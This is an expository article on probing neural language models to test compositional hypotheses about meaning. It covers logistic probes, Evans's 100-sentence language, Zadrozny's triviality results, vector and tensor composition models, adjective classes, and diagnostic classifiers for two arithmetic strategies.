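# Using probing to test compositional hypotheses about neural language models

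## What probing is and what a compositional hypothesis claims

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural language model holds internally as it processes text. A researcher records the vectors that the model computes for a set of sentences, then trains a small second model, the probe, to predict a property of each sentence from those vectors, such as whether its verb is in the past tense. A compositional hypothesis is a claim about how the meaning of a sentence arises from the meanings of its words. If a hypothesis implies that a model must compute a particular quantity to get from the words to the meaning of the sentence, a researcher can use a probe to look for that quantity.

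### Language models and their internal states

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. For example, it might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The network operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the word "linguistics" becomes three tokens, "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

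The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long in large models. At this stage, called the embedding layer, a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant in the context. For example, the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can take up information from "class". In the most common kind of model, attention uses only earlier tokens. A token's vector at a particular layer is called an internal state, or a representation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces 960 internal states for a ten-token sentence, in addition to the ten initial vectors.

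The model learns to produce these vectors during training. It predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. This process repeats over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The training objective includes nothing about tense, subjects or reference. If the internal states carry such information, the model learned it because it helped with prediction or accompanied something that did.

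### Reading tense off a vector

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal states encode the tense of a sentence's main verb. She collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one 1 for past tense ("The dog barked at the postman.") or 0 for present tense ("The dog barks at the postman."). She runs every sentence through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and stores one internal state per sentence, such as the last token's state at layer 12. The last token is a convenient choice in models where attention only reaches backwards, because it is the only position with access to the whole sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and also uses the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark.

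The researcher now has pairs of vectors and labels, and she fits a probe to them. A simple and common one is the logistic classifier. It has one weight for each number in the internal state h, plus a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is in the past tense. If internal states had only two numbers, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w · h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. This gives p = σ(2), or about 0.88, so the probe would classify the sentence as past. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average error over the training sentences, where the error is −log p for a past-tense sentence and −log(1 − p) for a present-tense one. A penalty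 on large weights makes it harder for the probe to fit patterns that appear in the training sentences only by chance.

A probe is judged by its accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. Suppose half of those sentences are in the past tense, so that guessing would get 50% right. If the probe gets 95% right, tense is decodable from the internal states at that layer. Decodability is relative to a baseline, here guessing, and to a probe family, the set of functions the probe is chosen from. A logistic probe is linear, so it can succeed only if a flat boundary separates most of the past-tense vectors from the present-tense ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore trained both a linear probe and a more flexible nonlinear one at each layer to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection.

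In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), probes for tense and aspect (the difference between "was walking" and "had walked", for instance) reached F1 scores above 90% at the embedding layer. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses. Attention has not yet mixed information between words at this layer, so a probe can detect tense there only from the forms of individual words. For example, "barked" and "barks" begin with different vectors. The scores rose in later layers, most of all for fine-grained combinations of tense and aspect. English often spreads these combinations over several words, as in "had been walking", so the rise is consistent with the idea that later layers put the words together, though a higher score alone does not show how they do it.

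High accuracy can also mislead, in two ways that Millière describes. The internal states may contain information that the model does not use in its predictions, or the probe may have learned the task itself, from surface cues or by memorising its training examples. Decoding alone establishes only a correlation. To show that the model relies on what the probe finds, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the internal states and observing what happens to the output.

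### Two readings of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, what a complex expression means is determined by what its parts mean and how they are put together. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, points out that philosophers always take the principle to imply tacitly that nothing else determines the meaning. The main support for the principle is that people easily understand sentences they have never encountered. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", and the obvious explanation is that knowing the words and the grammar is enough to understand both.

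Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, distinguish two readings of the principle of compositionality. The first is a claim about a language, that the meanings of the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of each whole. The second is a claim about a process, that speakers work out the meaning of a sentence by combining the meanings of its parts according to rules they tacitly know. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who first formulated the principle and named it after his teacher Gottlob Frege, used it to design artificial languages for science, not to describe psychology. The second reading gained support after Noam Chomsky and Richard Montague, from the late 1950s on, began treating formal theories as models of natural languages. Some philosophers rejected the principle outright. Gilbert Ryle thought it hopeless to look for one fixed contribution that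 a word makes to every sentence, because its use varies so much with context.

One of the two readings can be true when the other is false. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook may know what each of its sentences means without being able to break any of them into meaningful parts. She doesn't work out the meanings compositionally, even if the language itself is fully compositional. For the same reason, nothing inside a language model could show whether English is compositional. The inside of a model can only provide evidence about the claim about process, which is that this model arrives at something like the meaning of a sentence by way of the meanings of its parts.

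Whether neural networks are compositional is an open question, because we cannot tell from their design. Classical symbolic programs are compositional by construction because they operate on discrete symbols with an explicit structure. Millière and Buckner explain that neural networks have no such built-in mechanism and instead learn statistical regularities. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks would therefore either fail to account for the systematic character of language or succeed only by implementing a symbolic system.

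Testing the claim about process requires something more specific than the principle. A compositional account specifies what the parts of an expression mean, how they group together and which operations, called composition functions, combine their meanings. For example, an account of "very old house" might group "very" with "old" first, so that it needs a meaning for "very old" before it can produce one for the whole phrase. The meaning of "very old" is then an intermediate value, which a researcher can try to find with a probe.

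### Evans's language of 100 sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans published a small example that illustrates how the accounts differ. He imagined a language with 10 names and 10 predicates. Every sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences, such as "John is happy", "John is sad" and "Harry is happy".

One theory of this language has 20 entries, one for each name and each predicate, and a rule for combining them. In its entries, "John" refers to John and "is sad" applies to whatever is sad. The rule is that a name followed by a predicate is true exactly when the predicate applies to what the name refers to. It follows that "John is sad" is true exactly when John is sad. The other theory is a list of 100 entries, one for each sentence. Its entry for "John is sad" gives the same condition directly.

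The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence in the language, so they fit any judgement a speaker would make about the 100 sentences equally well. W. V. O. Quine, among others, doubted that evidence could ever show which of two such theories a speaker has.

Evans replied that the theories differ over what causes the judgements. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, reconstructs his idea. If a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory, a single state in her, corresponding to the entry for "John", helps cause her understanding of all ten "John" sentences. If she has the list, ten separate states help cause it, one for each sentence. Evans needed to require a single state because a speaker with the list also tends, in a thin sense, to take every "John" sentence to be about John. As Wright (1986) explains, the entries of the theory on this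 view describe the speaker's dispositions, not the contents of her beliefs.

One way to tell the two apart is to teach the speaker an eleventh name, "Zoe", using only the sentence "Zoe is happy". If she has the word-by-word theory, she can now understand nine more sentences, such as "Zoe is sad", whereas if she has the list, she has learned only that one sentence. Forgetting should differ too. If the state behind "John" fails, a speaker with the word-by-word theory should lose all ten "John" sentences together, while a speaker with the list could lose any one of them alone.

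Both tests rely on behaviour. The first is hard to run on language models because their training text is so large that researchers seldom know which combinations are new to them. Millière and Buckner describe one remedy, which is to train models on artificial datasets that leave out chosen combinations and then test them on those combinations. The other remedy is to examine the model's internal states. Russin and colleagues remark that one could in principle examine a speaker's internal states for compositional structure, but that in practice researchers have had to depend on behaviour. This practical obstacle largely disappears for a language model with open weights, because researchers can record every internal state for every sentence.

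Looking inside a speaker can also mislead, as the philosopher Martin Davies showed in 1987 with an imagined case. A speaker's brain stores the 100-entry list in 100 compartments. By coincidence the compartments form a grid, with all the "John" sentences in one row and all the "is sad" sentences in one column, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If nutrients stop reaching the "John" row, she loses all ten "John" sentences at once, as she would if she had the word-by-word theory, but she still has only the list. *Interpreting Images* describes a further condition that Davies added in response: if the speaker revises what she takes one sentence to mean, her understanding of other sentences that share its parts must change correspondingly. The grid fails this condition because each compartment holds its own information.

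Not everyone finds this sufficient. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical blog post, asks why an equally accidental mechanism could not also satisfy the condition about revision, and denies that the resulting state should be called knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, although Davies denied this of neural networks. For probing, the grid matters more than the word "knowledge". A language model gives "John" the same initial vector in every sentence that contains it, whatever the later layers do with that vector. A probe that detects "John" in ten sentences has therefore found a row of the grid, but a model that treated each sentence as a separate item could also pass that test.

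### Eliminating an account and identifying a function

Marro (2025), in *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs*, a review of 21 probing studies, suggests using probes mainly "to systematically eliminate implausible composition functions". He argues that finding a linguistic property with a probe does not show how the model reached it, and that the property may be incidental to what the model does. But when a probe does not find a property that some computation would have to produce, Marro takes this as a strong indication that the model did not perform that computation. How strongly a failed probe counts against a computation is open to dispute, but there is a clear logical difference between the two outcomes.

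Suppose an account of some expression requires an intermediate value V, and the researcher makes linking assumptions about where in the model V would be, when, and in what format. Together, the account and these assumptions imply that V can be decoded at a certain place. If a well-made probe fails to decode V there, either the account or one of the assumptions is false of the model. If the probe succeeds, the account has passed a test it could have failed, and so has every rival account that also requires V.

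Evans's language has such a rival, a third theory with 20 entries and no separate rule, because the rule is built into the predicates. Under its entry for "is sad", any name followed by "is sad" forms a sentence that is true exactly when the bearer of the name is sad. This theory handles "Zoe" as well as the first one did. Deriving the meaning of "John is sad" from it also requires first finding the reference of "John", so a probe that found this value in the right place would count against the list but not against either of the other theories. Davies thought that revision could distinguish these two. If the rule is a distinct item, one change to it should alter all 100 sentences at once, whereas a speaker with the third theory would have to change ten entries to get the same effect.

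Identification means showing that a model implements one particular function or algorithm rather than any alternative. It is much harder than elimination, since any finite set of results is compatible with many functions, including ones that nobody has thought of. Probing studies do not achieve it on their own, and Marro does not claim that they do. He allows probes a second role, as a check within a larger investigation of the model's mechanisms, where interventions can provide some of the evidence.

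Elimination applies to only one account at a time. Marro compared the 21 studies with a specific framework from formal semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true. He found much weaker evidence for the meanings of whole propositions than for those of words. He left open whether this is because the models lack compositional competence as that framework conceives it or because they produce similar behaviour in some other way. A theory with different parts, groupings or operations would predict different intermediate values, so the failure of the first theory would not count against it.

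## Stating a theory of meaning so that it can fail

A probe can count against a theory of meaning only if the theory rules something out. The principle of compositionality, in its usual wording, rules out very little. Writing it as an equation shows why, and what a researcher must add to test it.

### Compositionality as an equation

Let F be a syntactic rule that joins two expressions a and b into a larger one, F(a, b), and let m be the function that gives each expression its meaning. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, calls m compositional if for every such rule there is an operation G on meanings with

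m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

In other words, joining the words and then taking the meaning of the whole gives the same result as taking the meanings of the words and then combining them. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves structure from one domain to another. In Evans's language of 100 sentences, F puts a predicate after a name. If m("John") is John and m("is sad") is the set of sad things, G checks whether the person is in the set. Each syntactic rule can have its own G, but G's only inputs are the meanings of the words.

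The equation applies to structured expressions, not to strings of words. "Large horse painting", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, can mean a painting of a large horse or a large painting of a horse, depending on how the words are grouped. Each grouping counts as a separate expression with its own meaning.

An equivalent condition is easier to check. If two expressions have the same meaning, replacing one with the other inside a larger expression must not change what the larger expression means. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, prove that this substitution condition is equivalent to the equation, provided that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. If the equation holds, substitution preserves meaning because G returns the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. Conversely, if substitution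 never changes meaning, we can define G for two meanings x and y by picking any expressions a and b that have those meanings and letting G(x, y) be m(F(a, b)). Substitution guarantees that every choice of a and b gives the same result. The condition covers only replacements that leave a meaningful expression, so "likely" and "probable" could be synonyms even though we say "the Spurs are likely to win" and not "the Spurs are probable to win".

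A counterexample therefore consists of two synonyms and a context in which swapping one for the other changes the meaning of the whole. Belief reports are the best-known source of counterexamples. Suppose that "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats" mean the same, and let F be the rule that turns a sentence into a report that John believes it. If John thinks that perspiring is different from sweating, "John believes that Sally perspires" may be true while "John believes that Sally sweats" is false. Sentences with different truth values differ in meaning, so no operation G could produce the meanings of both reports from the one meaning that the shorter sentences share.

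Such a case counts against a particular assignment of meanings, and a better assignment may avoid the problem. Westerståhl discusses an example from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, who compared "A man is walking in the park. He whistles." with "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles." The opening sentences are true in the same circumstances, but only the first gives "he" someone to refer to. If meanings were truth conditions, substitution would fail. Groenendijk and Stokhof therefore replaced truth conditions with a dynamic notion of meaning, on which a sentence also affects how we interpret the sentences that follow it. The principle could count against truth conditions as meanings because people already agreed that the two discourses differ in meaning.

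### Why the principle alone excludes almost nothing

A language without synonyms contains no counterexamples to compositionality, however strange its meanings are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a language in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances and "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. The shared words contribute nothing recognisable, but the list of these three cases is still a function from the meanings of the parts to the meanings of the wholes.

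The same holds for Evans's list. If no two of the 10 names refer to the same person and no two of the 10 predicates mean the same, the 100 entries define an operation G that takes a name and a predicate and returns the entry for their combination. The equation therefore cannot distinguish the list from the word-by-word theory.

If a language does have troublesome synonyms, one can get rid of them by giving its expressions more finely divided meanings. In 1994, Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that this always works. For any meaning function m, however irregular, there is a new function μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

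μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s.t is the expression s followed by t. The equation on the left makes μ compositional, with a single operation that applies a function to an argument. The equation on the right lets us recover the old meaning of every expression from its new one.

The proof turns each meaning into a table. Zadrozny's example is "high seas", which means the open sea, so "high" does not have its usual sense. The new meaning of "high" is a table with three rows. One returns the old meaning of "high", another returns the meaning of "high wall" when the argument is "wall", and the third returns the open sea when the argument is "seas". This makes the idiom compositional, but only because the entry for "high" already contains the idiom's meaning. Requiring meanings to be computable would not rule out this construction, since Zadrozny also proves that μ is computable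 whenever m and the set of expressions are.

Two earlier results also seemed to show that compositionality alone rules nothing out. Theo Janssen proved in 1986 that any set of sentences that a computer program can list has a compositional grammar, whatever the sentences mean. Westerståhl replies that Janssen invents a grammar for the purpose and ignores any structure the sentences already had. Kracht accepts the proof but argues that its notion of compositionality does not match our intuitions. Johan van Benthem observed that any choice of word meanings and of operations for combining them determines a meaning for every complex expression. But we usually know what some complex expressions mean before we start, as in the example of the man in the park, and the calculated meanings may conflict with what we know.

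Westerståhl objects that Zadrozny's construction avoids the problem. If two synonyms behave differently in some context, μ gives them different tables, so they stop being synonyms and the counterexample disappears, even though nobody has learned anything about the two expressions that would justify the change. Westerståhl adds that one could do the same in a single line, by defining each expression's new meaning as the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so the new assignment is trivially compositional, and the old meaning remains as the second member of the pair.

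Pelletier recalls in *Semantic Compositionality* that he and Kazmi, also writing in 1998, objected that Zadrozny had produced at most a theory of "pointers to meanings". They also argued that a function mapping every expression to itself would do just as well, since it is compositional too and m still yields the old meanings. Pelletier also reports Josh Dever's related criticism that, in Zadrozny's tables, the row holding a word's old meaning plays no part in calculating the meaning of a phrase. One could change every old meaning without affecting the calculation.

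Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answered that one version of μ gives the same meaning to synonyms that are interchangeable everywhere, unlike the function that maps each expression to itself. No compositional function could give the same meaning to two expressions that are not interchangeable. They concluded that critics who want to preserve our ordinary judgements of synonymy are adding a requirement to the principle of compositionality.

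Whether this requirement was always part of the principle is largely a question of terminology. The equation excludes no meaning function if someone testing a theory is free to redefine the meanings. Dever's work also shows that one can always construct a compositional theory if only the meanings of whole sentences have to stay fixed, but not always if the words have to keep their meanings too. Exempting a single word from this second requirement removes the constraint from every sentence that contains it.

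It is easy to exempt a compositional theory from apparent counterexamples. In "Every person at the party ate steak unless they ate lobster", the word "unless" works like "or". In "No person at the party ate steak unless they ate lobster", it works like "and not", since the sentence means that everyone who ate steak also ate lobster. The meaning of "unless" therefore seems to depend on a word outside its phrase. Pelletier describes two repairs. We can give "unless" a vague meaning that "every" or "no" later makes precise, or treat it as two words that sound alike. He notes that the same repairs are available for many other apparent counterexamples. Either may be right for English, but if researchers can add them after seeing their results, no result can count against their theory.

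### The same trick with vectors

The argument carries over to the vectors in a neural network. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes the equation as

f(x) = f(xₐ) * f(x_b),

where f(x) is the vector for an input x, xₐ and x_b are its parts, and * is an operation that combines two vectors. He points out that if every input has its own derivation, meaning its own way of being built from parts, then some operation always fits perfectly. We simply define f(xₐ) * f(x_b) to be f(x).

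Suppose a model has these vectors for four words:

red = (1, 0), old = (0, 1), car = (2, 1), wine = (1, 3)

and these for three phrases:

red car = (5, −2), red wine = (0, 7), old car = (3, 3).

The following operation fits all three phrases without error:

(1, 0) * (2, 1) = (5, −2)
(1, 0) * (1, 3) = (0, 7)
(0, 1) * (2, 1) = (3, 3).

If we shuffled the phrase vectors or replaced them with random numbers, we could write down another operation that fits just as well. We can't learn anything about "old wine" from any of these operations.

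The trick requires different parts to have different vectors. If "car" and "automobile" had the same vector but "red car" and "red automobile" did not, no operation could fit both phrases, because they would violate the substitution condition. But two different words hardly ever have exactly the same vector in a language model, so this condition almost never rules out the trick.

Andreas concludes that "some pre-commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable". To see what such a commitment achieves, let * be addition. With the word vectors above, "red car" should be (3, 1) and it is not, so the account fails immediately. A researcher might reply that she had the wrong word vectors and choose new ones. She would still face a test, because addition implies that

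old wine = red wine + old car − red car = (0, 7) + (3, 3) − (5, −2) = (−2, 12).

If "old wine" has any vector other than the one addition requires, no choice of word vectors can make addition work. Real vectors never match exactly, so Andreas proposes a measure of how closely a chosen operation can reproduce them.

One of Zadrozny's examples shows that the grouping of the parts matters as much as the operation. Suppose that the meaning of a numeral is its value and that we build numerals by adding a digit on the right, so that "472" consists of "47" and "2". Suppose also that the operation must have the form aN + bD + c, where N is the value of the shorter numeral and D the value of the digit. The numerals 10, 11 and 20 fix the operation as 10N + D, and we can test it on every further numeral. For "472" it correctly gives 10 × 47 + 2.

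Numerals can also be built by adding a digit on the left, so that "472" consists of "4" and "72". The same three numerals fix the operation as 10D + N, which gives 40 + 72 = 112 for "472". Zadrozny proves that no polynomial of any degree would work, because the first digit stands for tens, hundreds or thousands depending on how many digits follow it. If numerals may begin with zero, even substitution fails, since "7" and "07" have the same value but "37" and "307" do not. We could repair the account by letting a numeral's meaning include its length as well as its value, but this would be a new account, with the additional commitment that anyone who reads numerals this way keeps track of their length.

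### Candidate theories and what they forbid

Theories of how meanings combine differ in how much they leave open. In truth-conditional semantics, every meaning has a type. Individuals have type e and truth values have type t, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the type of a function from meanings of type a to meanings of type b. In the simplest version, the only operation applies a function to an argument of the right type. "Jerry loves Paul" then works out as follows:

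1. "Jerry" and "Paul" have type e and refer to Jerry and Paul.
2. "Loves" has type ⟨e, ⟨e, t⟩⟩. It takes an individual x and returns a function, which takes an individual y and returns "true" exactly when y loves x.
3. Applying "loves" to Paul gives the meaning of "loves Paul", a function of type ⟨e, t⟩ that returns "true" for everyone who loves Paul.
4. Applying this function to Jerry gives a truth value, which is "true" exactly when Jerry loves Paul.

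Exchanging the names gives a different result, as it should. The theory rules out "Jerry Paul", because neither meaning can take the other as an argument. With this grouping, it also requires an intermediate value for "loves Paul" but none for "Jerry loves". However, it doesn't specify what the words mean. Zadrozny's construction also uses only function application. Types block it only where a function would have to apply to itself, and they still allow the meaning of "high" to be a function that makes an exception for seas.

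Vector addition is far stricter. In 2008, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata considered combining word vectors by adding them or by multiplying them component by component. For (1, 2) and (3, 0), the sum is (4, 2) and the product is (3, 0). Both operations ignore order, so "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" receive the same vector. The same problem arises for John Buridan's 14th-century view, quoted by Pagin and Westerståhl, that what a complex expression signifies is the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. They object that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" would then mean the same.

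Giving each position its own weight, as in αu + βv, makes addition sensitive to order, but the words still cannot interact. The difference between "red car" and "red wine" must be the same as the difference between "old car" and "old wine", because the adjective contributes the same vector to every noun. Multiplication lets the adjective's effect depend on the noun, but a component that is zero in either word must be zero in the phrase.

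Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed in 2010 that nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices, which are square tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. The vector for "red car" is the matrix for "red" multiplied by the vector for "car". Each component of the result can depend on every component of the noun's vector, so "red" can affect cars and wine differently. But the effect must be linear. If the vector for one noun is the average of the vectors for two others, the vector for "red" with that noun must be the average of the vectors for "red" with the other two.

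With vectors of 300 components, the matrix for each adjective has 90,000 adjustable numbers. Some matrix for "red" will therefore fit any phrase vectors for up to 300 nouns, as long as no noun vector is a weighted sum of the others. The account cannot fail on such a set, so testing it requires predictions for nouns outside the set.

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, which he developed around 1990, address a different problem, how one vector can record which word plays which part. Each word, or filler, is paired with a role by means of the tensor product ⊗, which multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the other. The sentence is the sum of these pairs:

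Jerry ⊗ subject + loves ⊗ verb + Paul ⊗ object.

If the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying the sum by the vector for "subject" recovers the vector for "Jerry" exactly. Swapping the names changes the sum, unlike in plain addition. But the fillers still cannot affect one another, since "Jerry" as a subject adds the same numbers to the sum for every sentence.

Tensor products preserve the parts of a sentence without computing its meaning, so they face an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for structured meanings in general. One can make any language compositional by saying that the meaning of "brown cow" is just the meanings of "brown" and "cow" in a certain arrangement. The encyclopedia objects that we would expect "cow" and "brown cow" to have the same general kind of meaning, and that it is far from obvious how to get truth conditions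 from such an arrangement. A tensor product account has to answer both points, and in particular has to specify how anything that reads the vector would use it.

DisCoCat, which Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark introduced in 2010, lets the grammar determine the shape of each meaning. A noun has the grammatical type n. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, meaning that it yields a sentence, s, after a noun on each side has cancelled the neighbouring symbol. The noun is a vector, and the verb is accordingly an array V with three indices, one for each symbol in its type. Component k of the sentence vector is

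Σᵢ Σⱼ Jerryᵢ × Vᵢₖⱼ × Paulⱼ,

which runs through all pairs of components of the two nouns. An adjective takes one noun and gives back another, so its array has two indices and is a matrix, as in Baroni and Zamparelli's proposal. DisCoCat allows a verb to treat every combination of subject and object components differently, but it requires the result to be linear in each noun. With 300 components throughout, a single verb has 27 million adjustable numbers.

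DisCoCat doesn't require vectors. Wang-Maścianica and Coecke (2021), in *Talking Space*, keep the grammar but use relations between places in space instead of vectors. On a chessboard, "next to" is the set of all pairs of adjacent squares, and applying it to c3 gives the eight squares around c3. DisCoCat is thus a way of connecting meanings, and a testable account also has to specify the meaning spaces and the arrays or relations for individual words.

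### Three kinds of adjective

Adjectives are a convenient test of whether an account is too strong, because phrases with the same grammatical form support different inferences. "This is a red car" entails that the thing is red and that it is a car. If it is also a gift, it is a red gift. Linguists call adjectives like "red" intersective, because the set of red cars is the intersection of the set of red things and the set of cars.

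Adjectives like "skilful" are instead subsective, which means they pick out a subset of what the noun applies to. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but if she also plays the violin, she isn't necessarily a skilful violinist. "Fake" is privative, because a fake gun is not a gun.

Suppose that every adjective intersects with its noun:

m(adjective noun) = m(adjective) ∩ m(noun).

On one theory, an adjective and a noun each denote a set, and a phrase combining them denotes the intersection. Testing this theory only on "red car" would not reveal its mistakes. If Anna is a skilful surgeon, the theory implies that she belongs to the set of skilful things, so if she is also a violinist, it wrongly implies that she is a skilful violinist. It also wrongly implies that every fake gun is a gun.

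Multiplying vectors component by component can give exactly the same theory as intersection. If each component stands for one object, with a 1 if the word applies to the object and a 0 if it doesn't, the product of "red" and "car" has a 1 for each red car and a 0 everywhere else. The product of "fake" and "gun" can only have a 1 where "gun" has one, so this theory, like intersection, wrongly implies that every fake gun is a gun.

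Pelletier reports that formal semanticists usually treat adjectives as functions that take a noun's meaning and select a subset. "Skilful" can then select different people from the surgeons than from the violinists. But if noun meanings were just sets of individuals, and a town's surgeons and violinists were the same people, the two nouns would have the same meaning there, and the skilful surgeons would have to be the skilful violinists. A noun's meaning must therefore contain more than a set, such as the people it would apply to in other possible circumstances.

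Even this theory is too strong for "fake gun", because fake guns are not a subset of guns. The theory could be kept if "gun" sometimes covers fake guns too, as it seems to when someone asks whether a gun is real or fake, but the hypothesis has to include that claim about the noun from the start. Otherwise, the theory has to let adjectives be any functions from noun meanings to noun meanings. An adjective's type then implies nothing about which inferences are valid, so the account needs a separate constraint for each class: "red" must always intersect the noun's set with one fixed set, "skilful" must always return a subset of the noun's set, and "fake" must always return a set that does not overlap with the noun's set.

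"Red" may not be an intersective adjective. Pelletier notes that red hair, red wine and red apples are red in different ways. Sometimes even the noun doesn't settle what the adjective contributes. He cites a story by Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer in which monsters like King Kong are about to meet Jumbo, an elephant of at least normal size. Someone can truthfully say that Jumbo doesn't stand a chance because he is "only a small elephant", meaning small compared with the monsters rather than with other elephants. A researcher should check how people understand her phrases before she assigns an adjective to a class.

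Matrices can accommodate all three classes. In a toy example, the first component of a noun vector represents what something looks like and the second whether it works, so "gun" is (1, 1). A matrix for "fake" could keep the first component and reverse the sign of the second, which gives (1, −1) for "fake gun". If something counts as a gun only when its second component is positive, a fake gun is not a gun. The same matrix gives "fake fake gun" the same vector as "gun", a prediction one could test. A tensor product would instead store "fake" as the modifier and "gun" as the noun, and some further process would have to infer that a fake gun is not a gun.

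A theory that accommodates more cases is not necessarily better, because it may do so by ruling out less. This is partly why matrices succeed on "skilful surgeon", where intersection makes a definite prediction and fails.

### What to write down before the test

A hypothesis about how meanings combine can fail only if it specifies the following in advance:

- Primitives: which expressions count as simple, and what their meanings or vectors are. If the researcher is free to add a second "unless" or a special entry for "high" when a prediction fails, she has a version of Zadrozny's tables.
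- Grouping: which parts combine first, and whether an operation has access only to the parts it joins. Pagin and Westerståhl describe weaker forms of compositionality in which an operation can also use the meanings of smaller parts further down. These forms tolerate cases that the ordinary principle forbids.
- Operations: which family of functions may combine the meanings, and which numbers in them remain adjustable. "Some function of the two vectors" excludes nothing, "a matrix for each adjective" excludes something once there are enough nouns, and "the sum of the two vectors" already makes a prediction about a fourth phrase from three others.
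- Domain: which expressions the account covers. Idioms are an obvious exclusion. New compounds are harder, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, "dog spoon" can mean a spoon with a picture of a dog on it or the spoon that the dogs have been licking, depending on the occasion.
- Rival: which other account the hypothesis competes with, and an expression in the domain on which they disagree. The subsective and intersective theories agree about "red car", so a test that separates them needs phrases such as "skilful surgeon".

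## Deriving predictions about internal states

A researcher who has specified her theory's primitives, grouping, operations and domain, and chosen a rival, still cannot predict anything about a model's internal states. For example, truth-conditional semantics requires "loves Paul" in "Jerry loves Paul" to have a meaning, which is a function from individuals to truth values. The theory does not connect this function to any vector that a model computes for the sentence. Even a theory that uses vectors, such as DisCoCat, describes its own vectors rather than the model's.

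To get a prediction, the researcher has to add linking assumptions about which intermediate values the model computes, where it stores them and in what format. She can't take the values directly from the theory, because a model may combine words in a different order. In "Jerry loves Paul", the theory groups "loves" with "Paul", but a model that processes words from left to right could combine "Jerry" with "loves" before it reaches "Paul" and still get the right meaning.

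A value's location is a token and a layer. The model's architecture rules out some locations. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, no internal state before "Paul" can depend on that word, so the meaning of "loves Paul" cannot appear before "Paul". It might not appear until the full stop, and it could appear in any layer. A value's format is how the numbers in a vector encode it, which determines which probe families could read it.

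### Two strategies for arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) introduced this way of testing theories in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, using small networks that solve arithmetic problems. They called their probes diagnostic classifiers. The arithmetic language contains the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its value. Brackets surround every operation, so the grouping is unambiguous, and the language has no idioms.

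They described two strategies for working out the value of an expression while reading it one symbol at a time. The recursive strategy evaluates each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it stores the result so far and the operator waiting to be applied, then starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the stored result with the bracket's value.

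The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. To get the signs right, it tracks a mode, either "add" or "subtract". A minus sign reverses the mode, an opening bracket stores it, and a closing bracket restores the mode stored at the matching opening bracket.

For the expression ( 8 − ( ( 5 − 7 ) − 2 ) ), the strategies hold the following values after each symbol:

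| Symbol | Recursive result | Cumulative result | Cumulative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | add |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | add |
| − | 8 | 8 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 8 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 8 | subtract |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | subtract |
| − | 5 | 3 | add |
| 7 | −2 | 10 | add |
| ) | −2 | 10 | subtract |
| − | −2 | 10 | add |
| 2 | −4 | 12 | add |
| ) | 12 | 12 | subtract |
| ) | 12 | 12 | add |

Both strategies end with 12, so we cannot tell from the answer which one a network uses. But after reading the 7, the recursive strategy holds −2 and the cumulative strategy holds 10. The −2 is the value of ( 5 − 7 ), a part of the expression, whereas the 10 is the value of 8 − 5 + 7, which is not a part of the expression as the brackets group it. A network could therefore give every expression the value compositional semantics assigns to it without computing the values of some of its parts.

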